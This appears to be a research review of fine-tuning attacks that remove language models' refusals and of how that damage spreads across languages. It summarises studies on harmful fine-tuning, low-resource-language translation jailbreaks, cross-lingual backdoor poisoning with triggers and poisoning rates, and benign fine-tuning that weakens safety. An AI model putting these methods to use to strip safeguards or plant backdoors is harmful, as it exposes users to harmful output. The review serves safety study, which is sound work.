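# Fine-tuning attacks in one language that remove safety across languages

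## Fine-tuning, refusals and the languages a model speaks

A fine-tuning attack trains a language model further on harmful examples to remove its refusals. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in English, but many large models now answer in dozens of languages. A model that loses its refusals through training in one language often loses them in others, including languages that were not in the training examples. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when a change made by training in one language also appears in others.

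### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a developer feeds a neural network an enormous collection of documents and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. Most of that text is usually English. According to *MPO* (2025), a paper on multilingual safety training, English is the dominant language of Meta's Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-2, while English and Chinese are both dominant in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Smaller languages make up very little of the text. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, Afrikaans and Swahili each have a share of 0.0095%, Zulu 0.0011% and Xhosa 0.0007%, according to Marx and Dunaiski's *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

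After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Safety alignment trains it to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. Developers mostly do this in two ways. In instruction tuning, they train the model on example requests with good responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Testers then try to provoke harmful output (red teaming), and developers fix the problems this reveals.

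English dominates this stage too. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics venues and counted 118 English-only safety papers for 2024, against 35 on other languages or on several. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. Of 24 top-ranking models with a published report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming. In September 2026, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) still described red teaming and content filtering as mostly centred on English.

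### How users retrain a finished model

Fine-tuning is additional training on a small, specific dataset, typically a few dozen to a few thousand example conversations. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in its house style. Each example holds a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and the desired answer *a*. If θ stands for the model's existing weights, training looks for the change Δθ that makes the desired answers as probable as possible:

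$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This expression has no term for safety or for preserving the model's earlier refusals. If the desired answers are harmful, training raises their probability just as readily as that of harmless ones.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers, which the model adds to the frozen ones when it runs.

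With hosted fine-tuning, users customize a model while the vendor keeps the weights. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the outputs they want, OpenAI trains the model, and the customer then sends requests to the result. Before deployment, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft checks both the training data and the finished model, and it rejects a training job if its filters find harmful content above a set severity.

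OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Other companies still offer hosted fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the models that Amazon's customers can tune. Thinking Machines' Tinker service tunes open-weight models with LoRA, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

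The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and train it. No vendor sees the training data or tests the result. Some open-weight models can also be tuned through a hosted service, but that service's safeguards protect only the hosted copy. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes one such model, Inkling, which Tinker's customers can tune on the company's machines.

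### The English result of 2023

Nearly all later work on the subject builds on an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its hosted service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from downloaded weights, each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 different harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

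Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it cannot account for the rise. Because a few examples undid safety training on thousands or millions, Qi and colleagues concluded that such training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

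Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. After training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave all 100 the top harm score, which suggests that better screening could have stopped that particular dataset.

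These results are dated. OpenAI will shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026, and 88.8% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of such an attack on a hosted service today. Later studies use the same design, with a small harmful training set, separate harmful test prompts and an automatic judge, but change the languages.

### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language has little text and few tools available for training models. Many authors grade languages from 0 to 5 on the scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The scale is based on the number of Wikipedia pages in a language and the number of labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for some task) for it in two large catalogues.

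| Class | Examples | Share of graded languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Greenlandic | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Languages like Warlpiri, spoken in central Australia, rank at the bottom, with virtually no text to train on. Only seven languages, including English, are at the top.

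The Joshi scale is a rough guide. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, argue that sorting languages by available data alone can misplace them, and other authors define "low-resource" differently. For example, Afrikaans is in class 3 with Ukrainian and Hebrew, which Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, treat as mid-resource. Marx and Dunaiski call Afrikaans low-resource, as they do any language with less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Swahili has the same share but is a class lower on the Joshi scale. Studies that disagree about "low-resource languages" may have tested different kinds of language.

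### How studies measure safety in many languages

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) used a set-up typical of the field. They machine-translated harmful English examples into eight languages for training, then tested the models in nine languages on two multilingual collections of harmful prompts, MultiJail (315 prompts) and Aya Redteaming (about 1,000). Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a separate classifier that labels text as safe or harmful), and Llama-3.1-405B, a large general model, judged each answer alongside its prompt. The violation rate is the share of prompts whose answers both judges called harmful. Other studies report a compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing, whatever the answer contains.

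Each step can distort the result, starting with translation. In a 2023 test by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 misread "script" in a translated request for hacking code as the script of a play. Translation software also misses harms specific to a culture. In parts of South-East Asia, "banana" is an insult for Asian people who have adopted Western ways, and a list of slurs translated from English will not include it. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) makes the same objection for Taiwanese Mandarin, arguing that a safety classifier needs cultural knowledge from pretraining and that translated safety data is not enough.

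Some researchers check a translation by translating it back into English and comparing it with the original. When Marx and Dunaiski kept the prompts that scored well in this check, only 47 of the 314 in their copy of MultiJail remained. These are probably the simpler sentences, so the filtering makes the test set cleaner but also narrower.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that models give less relevant responses in low-resource languages because they follow instructions less well there. A garbled reply to a harmful request is harmless, so it lowers the violation rate just as a refusal does. When human readers labelled GPT-4's replies to prompts in Hmong, a language of China and South-East Asia, they marked 67% as unclear, 29% as harmful and 5% as refusals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) notes that free-form answers in weakly supported languages often confound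 a safety failure with a basic language failure. In studies of fine-tuning attacks, this mostly makes refusals look better preserved than they are. A low violation rate after an attack may mean that the model still refuses in that language, or that it never wrote the language well enough to do harm.

In the last step, a judge model decides whether each answer is harmful. Some studies give the judge the answer in its original language, which the judge may handle poorly. Others translate the answer into English first, which can blur a harmful detail or make nonsense look coherent. To reduce false alarms, Poppi and colleagues counted an answer as a violation only if both of their judges agreed, but this leaves out any violation that one judge misses. Human readers avoid some of these problems but are slow and expensive, so human-labelled studies tend to be small.

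An average over languages can hide the worst cases even when every label is right. In their 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues reworked published harmlessness scores for Vicuna, an open model. It averaged 69.3 out of 100 over ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

### Translating the prompt is a different attack

The best-known multilingual attack involves no training. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach ran 520 harmful English prompts through Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. Fewer than 1% of the prompts got a harmful answer in English, compared with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. None of the eight high- and mid-resource languages passed 15%. An attacker who could try all four low-resource languages and keep whichever worked would have succeeded on 79% of the prompts. The researchers' explanation is that safety training had failed to generalise to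 languages in which GPT-4 was still capable enough to be harmful.

That gap has narrowed, at least on the models that Marx and Dunaiski tested. They sent their 47 well-translated prompts to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu (about eight prompts) and 13.0% in Swahili. Language did not statistically predict whether an answer was harmful. They cite a 2023 measurement of 83.5% for Swahili on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The sample is small, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were no longer the newest when the study appeared in May 2026. The study therefore supports little beyond a claim about plain translation on those models.

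In the same study, long conversations that approached a harmful goal in stages still worked, but they succeeded more often in English, 73% of the time on average, than in any of the four African languages. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates in Zulu and Xhosa to poor translation, and those rates did rise by 12 to 13 points when native speakers reworded the prompts and steered the conversations. But human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to fix, so part of the gain must come from people adapting to the model's replies.

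Translating a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and exploits a gap in its safety training, which the developer of a hosted model can close for everyone with better training or a filter. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights, so the attacker can then make harmful requests in plain English. If the attacker has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot repair the altered copy. A fix for translated prompts therefore gives no assurance that a model will withstand fine-tuning. Poppi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples in a single language raised violation rates in all the languages they tested.

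Three questions follow. Does a fine-tuning attack in one language always weaken safety in the others, and by as much? Does a model store its safety independently of language, in weights that several languages share or in a single refusal direction, so that one attack can remove it everywhere? A refusal direction is the vector in a model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts and drives refusal. Do data screens, guard models and training defences built around English work against attack data in other languages?

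## Experiments that train on harmful data in one or two languages

The 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 used English for both the harmful training examples and the test prompts. Poppi and colleagues, from Meta and four universities, ran the same kind of attack with nine training languages and nine test languages. They released a preprint in October 2024 and published the final version in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

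### The same hundred examples in nine languages

The researchers attacked two small multilingual models from 2024, Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with roughly seven and eight billion weights. They randomly drew 100 harmful request-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public English collection of about 30,000 pairs, around half of them harmful. They translated these with Bing's translator into Italian, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Arabic and Tagalog, then trained a separate copy of each model on each language's version.

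Every version contains the same hundred requests and answers, so the choice of topics cannot explain a difference in results between the Bengali and English copies. But the quality of the machine translation and how well the model could already read the text vary between languages, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from the effect of the language itself.

### Counting a violation

The violation rate depends on the study's two judge models, Llama Guard 3 and Llama-3.1-405B. Let $D_j(x, y)$ be 1 if judge *j* calls the answer *y* to prompt *x* harmful, and 0 if not. For *N* prompts the violation rate is

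$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{D_1(x_i, y_i),\ D_2(x_i, y_i)\}$$

The minimum is 1 only when both judges return 1.

The rule can understate the violation rate in a language that the judges read less well. As an invented example, suppose a model gives six harmful answers to ten harmful prompts in English. Both judges recognise all six, so the violation rate is 60%. The model also gives six harmful answers to the same prompts in Bengali, but one judge misses the first and second, and the other misses the third and fourth. Both judges recognise only two answers, so the violation rate is 20%, although each judge alone would have reported 40%.

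Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that their judges' sensitivity to different languages may affect the rates.

### Results after training in English

The table gives the results for Qwen-2 before and after training on the 100 English examples. The last two columns show its scores on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects.

| Test language | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
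|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 54.2 | 51.1 |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 50.5 | 42.0 |

The training data contained no Italian, Chinese, Arabic or Bengali text, yet the violation rate in each of those languages rose by between 31 and 49 percentage points. On a test the size of MultiJail (315 prompts), the sampling error for a rate near 50% is five or six points in either direction. The differences between English, Italian and Chinese are well inside that margin, but Arabic and especially Bengali look lower.

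Bengali had the highest violation rate before the attack and the lowest after it. The high starting rate fits the older finding that safety training works less well in less well-supported languages. The low final rate is harder to interpret. After the attack, the languages rank in the same order by violation rate as by the model's original MMLU score. This would be expected if the attack removed refusals in every language and the model then wrote usable harmful answers more often in the languages it knew better. But five languages are too few to establish that, and the pattern would be similar if the judge missed more violations in Arabic and Bengali.

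The Llama-3.1 results are some evidence that the judges did not cause Qwen-2's lower violation rate in Bengali. After the same English training, Llama-3.1's violation rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali. The same two judges scored both models' answers, so if they could not recognise harmful Bengali, Llama-3.1's Bengali rate should have been low too. The more likely cause is that Qwen-2 writes Bengali poorly, though the judges may also be less accurate on badly written Bengali than on fluent Bengali.

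The researchers drew one set of 100 examples and report a single rate for each combination of model, training language and test language. The large effect, a rise of tens of points in every language, appears in both Qwen-2 and Llama-3.1, but a gap of a few points between two languages could well change with a different hundred examples.

### Training in the other languages

The full experiment covers every combination of training language and test language. Poppi and colleagues report that after an attack in any one of the nine languages, violation rates were high in that language and in all the others, including for the copies trained on Bengali and Tagalog examples, the two least well-supported languages in the set. An attacker therefore does not need English data to remove refusals in English.

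The paper does not rank the training languages by the damage they do, so the grid does not show whether a Bengali attack is weaker or stronger than an English one. It also leaves out the languages with the fewest resources. Bengali and Tagalog are both in class 3 on Joshi and colleagues' scale of language resources, above Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba.

The researchers single out as odd that Qwen-2, after training on Chinese examples, had a higher violation rate in English than in Chinese. They suggest that Chinese training may leave more of the original safety intact in Chinese, while English may be more open to damage. They add that the judges' sensitivity and differences in sentence structure could also contribute, but they do not run a test that would distinguish between these explanations. Anyone who tested that model only in Chinese would have underestimated how unsafe it had become.

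The grid compares each attacked model with the untouched original, but not with a model fine-tuned on the same number of harmless examples in the same languages. Harmless data can also change how often a model refuses across languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that compliance with unsafe prompts rose up to fourfold in some settings. Some of the rise in the grid may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than the harmful content. A rise from 0% to about 50% after only 100 examples is large enough that the harmful content must account for much of it, but the experiment does not measure how much.

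### Whether the attacked models stayed capable

Poppi and colleagues conclude that an attack in one language can undo a model's safety in many "without hurting its original multilingual capability". Whether the model keeps its abilities matters because a model that lost them along with its refusals would be much less dangerous.

The claim holds for English and Chinese, where Qwen-2's MMLU scores rose slightly, and roughly for Arabic and Italian, where they fell by 3.1 and 3.6 points. It fails for Bengali, where the score fell from 50.5 to 42.0. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing alone earns about 25, and Qwen-2 lost a third of its above-chance score in Bengali. The average over the five languages fell only from 59.6 to 57.3, which hides the drop in Bengali.

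The drop in the Bengali score seems unrelated to the training language. Qwen-2 also scored 42.0 in Bengali after training on Italian examples, and 42.4 after Chinese ones. Its English scores were similarly close, at 69.4 and 69.5. Something common to all the runs lowered the Bengali score, perhaps the short question-and-answer style of the data or further training itself. The researchers report MMLU scores only for the copies trained on English, Italian and Chinese, so it is unknown whether training in Bengali would have protected the model's Bengali or damaged it further.

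Llama-3.1's scores fell less. After English training, its score went from 66.3 to 65.7 in English, from 57.1 to 55.9 in French and from 42.9 to 41.8 in Hindi. In Tagalog it rose from 31.9 to 32.6, but the model had little ability to lose there because it started only about seven points above guessing.

A later benchmark, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), runs standard attacks on open-weight models and sets a stricter test. It counts an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, drops by no more than 10% of its original value. The limit is necessary because without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Under the same rule for MMLU in each language, the attack on Qwen-2 would pass in English, Italian, Chinese and Arabic but fail in Bengali, where the model lost 17% of its original score.

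Multiple-choice scores are also an indirect measure here, because an attacked model has to write text to do harm. Choosing the right option in Bengali takes less skill than writing a clear paragraph of Bengali instructions.

### Backdoors that cross languages

A backdoor is a behaviour planted by training that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether a backdoor planted through one or two languages also works in others. They assumed an attacker who slips bad examples into a shared instruction-tuning dataset, for instance through a collaborative annotation project, but does not control the training.

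The planted behaviours were producing a fixed hostile sentence, politely refusing a reasonable request, and inserting a brand name. None of these is a loss of refusals, and the refusal backdoor makes a model refuse too much. The study is therefore evidence about cross-lingual transfer in general, and only indirectly about safety alignment.

Most of the experiments used the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. The training mix held 5,000 examples in each of twelve languages, six European and six Asian. When He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples in one language, 1.7% of the whole mix was poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of test questions containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. In these tests, the trigger was in the same language as the question.

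When the hostile sentence was in one language, the success rate in that language was above 99%. The attack transferred mainly among Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese, where poisoning any one raised the success rate in the others above 50%. Poisoning two languages, one European and one Asian, worked much better. The next table gives the success rates for BLOOM after the researchers poisoned Spanish and Indonesian.

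| Test language | Hostile sentence | Refusal in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 88.7% |
| French | 98.7% | 65.5% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 86.7% |
| English | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Chinese | 92.3% | 96.8% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 5.8% |
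| German | 0.0% | 21.5% |

The backdoor for the hostile sentence worked 61.6% of the time on average across the twelve languages, but it almost always worked in seven of them and almost never in four. He et al. attribute the failures to BLOOM's pretraining data, which lacked German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. This explains the table well but the single-language results less well, since the hostile sentence did spread from Russian and Japanese, among other languages.

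The attack also worked with less poisoned data. When 5% of the examples in each of two languages were poisoned, or 0.8% of the training mix, the average success rate across the twelve languages was above 65% for refusals in English. It was above 40% for both the hostile sentence and refusals in the question's own language. The rates stopped rising beyond 20% per language.

### The hosted models and the 26-language result

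He and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's hosted service. Because OpenAI's models have a guardrail against hate speech, they concentrated on planted refusals. They trained each model on only one language, with 20% of the examples poisoned. That is about twelve times the share in the single-language BLOOM runs, and the results are not directly comparable.

When poisoned in French, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the planted refusal in more than 95% of cases in the European languages and more than 80% in the Asian ones, except Thai, where rates were low. GPT-4o averaged 99.5% over the twelve languages after French poisoning and 99.7% after Chinese poisoning.

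The most widely quoted figure from the study, an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages, comes from a different test. The researchers questioned GPT-4o in French or Chinese, whichever language the poisoned data was in, and asked it to reply in one of 26 languages. The rate was above 98% for every language but Yoruba, where it was 95.7% after French poisoning and 88.7% after Chinese. Because only the language of the reply changed, the result shows that GPT-4o can produce the planted refusal in 26 languages, but not that a question in Yoruba would have set off the backdoor. The evidence that the backdoor transfers to questions in other languages covers the original twelve languages, none of them African.

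Several checks support the study's main claim. The researchers used four multilingual tests of reasoning and comprehension to compare backdoored models with a model that had the same training without the poison. The largest drop in score was in Thai, from 38.5% to 34.9% on a test of logical inference. They repeated the GPT-4o attack on 2,000 questions from a separate dataset, and it succeeded 99.9% of the time with French poisoning and 98.1% with Chinese. Success rates were still about 95% when they made the model's output highly random.

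They also plotted BLOOM's internal activations. Questions in other languages that triggered the backdoor lay closer to the poisoned examples than questions that did not. A low-dimensional plot like this is suggestive, but it cannot show that the closeness causes the transfer.

He and colleagues read their results as a warning that stronger models are more exposed. For refusals in the question's own language, the average success rate was almost twice as high for the BLOOM version with 7.1 billion weights as for the version with 560 million, and GPT-4o transferred more evenly than GPT-3.5-turbo. Google's Gemma, which the researchers describe as mostly an English model, reached an average of 95% in three of the attack settings. Llama 3 is the counterexample, because it beats Gemma on several public benchmarks but had an average success rate below 12% for the hostile sentence and for refusals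 in English. This was partly because the measure looked for English output, while Llama 3 tended to produce its hostile sentences and refusals in the language of the question. When the researchers also counted those replies, Llama 3's rates rose considerably but stayed below the other models'. Capability probably affects how exposed a model is, but does not determine it alone.

The study complicates Poppi and colleagues' explanation of their own results, which is that a model keeps its safety information in weights that all its languages share. If a meaningless hostile sentence also spreads from Spanish and Indonesian to Vietnamese in BLOOM, which had no safety training to lose, then fine-tuning can carry behaviour across languages without safety alignment playing a part. Harmful fine-tuning may transfer across languages simply because a multilingual model that learns a behaviour in one language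 tends to show it in the others it knows well. Shared safety weights could still exist, but the behavioural evidence can be explained without them.

### Newer and larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full grid of training and test languages on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *TamperBench*, in which Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, from the Llama 3 (Meta), Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Mistral families. One of their nine attacks follows Poppi and colleagues' design, with the harmful examples in French.

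They scored the result with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful English prompts with a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards answers for being specific and convincing as well as compliant. For each model and attack they tried up to 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful outcome that met the limit on lost ability. The average score over the 21 models was:

| Attack | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| Harmful full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
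| Harmful LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |

French examples were almost as effective as ordinary ones at making these models answer harmful English prompts. The gap of 0.05 or 0.06 is hard to attribute to language, since the underlying datasets may also differ. The score of 0.76 doesn't measure how much safety the attack removed, because the 21 models include base versions without the later instruction and safety training, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before the attack. The benchmark gives good evidence that the attack still transfers from French to English in a newer family such as Qwen3, but it provides no evidence about the other eight test languages that Poppi and colleagues used.

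Published experiments that use harmful data to measure the loss of refusals across languages seem to stop at models of about eight billion weights. Hossain and colleagues also attacked Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but they did not run the French attack on these two. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, the two models reached 0.86 and 0.93, against 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight models of the same families, so the larger models were no better protected against ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The GPT-4o results also show that a planted behaviour can spread between languages in a large commercial model. A large model would therefore probably lose its refusals across languages too.

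*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers trained Tiny Aya models, which have 3.35 billion weights, on unsafe English text and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The misalignment appeared in all eight languages, though unevenly. Hausa and Yoruba are in class 2 on the Joshi scale, one class below Bengali, so harmful English training can affect languages at least that low on the scale. As with the backdoors, the behaviour that spread was different from a plain loss of refusals.

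### Low-resource training languages

These experiments leave open whether harmful data in a low-resource language does more or less damage than the same data in English, which matters to anyone who screens training data. A model that understands the language poorly may learn little from the examples, and machine translation may have garbled them. But if the model understands the examples well enough to learn to comply with harmful requests, their language should hardly matter.

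The best evidence comes from He and colleagues, who planted refusals in models as a backdoor. When they poisoned only Thai data, GPT-3.5-turbo learned the backdoor in Thai, but the average success rate in the other languages was 3.7%. The same attack on GPT-4o gave 95.0%. They suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo had too little training in Thai. When they poisoned Japanese data, the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo spread to Chinese and Korean but hardly any further. Poisoning English data also transferred relatively poorly in GPT-3.5-turbo, with an average of 70.8%, compared with 97.0% in GPT-4o.

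If that is right, the damage from training in a low-resource language depends more on the model than on the language. Harmful examples in Yoruba might barely affect a model that is poor at Yoruba and do nearly full damage to one that is good at it. Such attacks would become more effective as models improve in smaller languages. But this extrapolates from a planted refusal in Thai to the removal of safety in languages with far less text than Thai. The only direct check is the Bengali and Tagalog results of Poppi and colleagues, which show that the attack works in both languages on two models, but not how it compares with English.

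No published experiment appears to have trained a safety-aligned model on harmful data in a language below that level, such as Swahili, Yoruba or Zulu, and then measured its refusals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review with a particular focus on African languages, cites only one study in its passage on fine-tuning attacks, and that study used harmless data.

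The results of the missing experiment would be hard to interpret in the training language itself. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. The model's refusal rate made it look very safe, but the researchers found that it could not write much Hausa and that almost all its refusals were of low quality. *AfriGuard* (2026) also warns against interpreting refusal rates without a score for writing quality.

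Labeling answers only as harmful or not is too coarse for such languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of harmful prompts for African languages, adds a third label, deflection, for answers that miss the point or make no sense. Models deflected far more often in Igbo than in Chichewa, though the benchmark places both in the same resource tier, and they gave their clearest explicit refusals in Swahili. Deflection was also more common in African languages than in English when the prompts were harmless, which suggests poor comprehension rather than caution. If an attack on a Swahili-speaking model turned refusals into nonsense, the violation rate would hardly change, but the three labels would show the difference.

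A simpler way to test for damage is to train the model on harmful examples in Swahili or Yoruba and test it in English, where the model writes fluently and the judges are most reliable. A low violation rate in English would then be hard to blame on weak writing or judging. It would mean either that the attack did not carry over or that the model had learned little from the examples. Testing in the training language too, with deflection scored as a separate label, would help distinguish these two explanations.

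## Experiments that train on harmless data in another language

The results of Poppi and colleagues could be due to the harmful content of the examples, the change of language, or fine-tuning itself, and separating these causes requires a harmless control. Training on harmless data removes the first cause, so if a model complies with more harmful requests after training on everyday questions in Portuguese, harmful content cannot be the reason.

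In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless English data weakened the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. The damage differed between categories of harm with every harmless dataset they used, and they suggested that the original safety training might have covered some categories better than others. In multilingual experiments, the damage also differs between languages and models.

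### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues ran the largest such experiment for *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 English requests with answers, checked by hand that none concerned toxic language or harmful subjects, and used the same model to translate the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

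The researchers fine-tuned six small models, two each from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights each. They trained each model on each language three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Including the original models and extra runs with longer or lighter training, they evaluated 357 models.

The researchers tested every copy in English and in its own training language, using SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful English prompts on 44 topics. Native speakers reviewed machine translations of all the prompts and rewrote any that had changed the meaning. The researchers translated non-English answers back into English, and a judge model labeled each answer as complying with the request or not.

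This design includes the control that Poppi and colleagues lacked, since one copy of each model was trained on the same harmless examples in English. But the copy trained on Danish, for example, was tested only in Danish and English, not in a third language such as Hindi. The experiment can therefore show damage in the training language and transfer to English, but not transfer to other languages.

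### Compliance rose in some models and fell in others

The table gives compliance rates for the three smallest models.

| Model | Training language | English prompts, before | English prompts, after | Training-language prompts, before | Training-language prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
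| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

In Gemma-3-1B, harmless English examples alone raised compliance with English prompts by 35 points. Portuguese examples raised it by 42 and Hindi by 47, so most of the increase came from fine-tuning itself and a smaller part from the change of language. In Llama-3.2-1B, English examples raised compliance by only 4 points, while Portuguese and Hindi raised it by 15 and 16, so most of the increase came from the change of language.

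After the same training, the Hindi copy of Llama-3.2-1B became more compliant in English and less compliant in Hindi, so testing it in only one language would have given the wrong idea of how it behaved in the other.

Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the six models, complied with fewer harmful prompts after every kind of training in the table. It already complied with 83.2% of the English prompts before training, so there was little room for that rate to rise. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training damaged the model, because it also complied with fewer ordinary requests afterwards. The drop in its compliance to 4.8% in Hindi is therefore weak evidence of better safety.

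The larger models changed less in English but could change a lot in the training language. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed after English training, and training in other languages generally made it refuse more English prompts. But after Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before, which testing only in English would have missed. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whatever the training language, but of the non-English languages, only Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish training made it more compliant in the training language itself.

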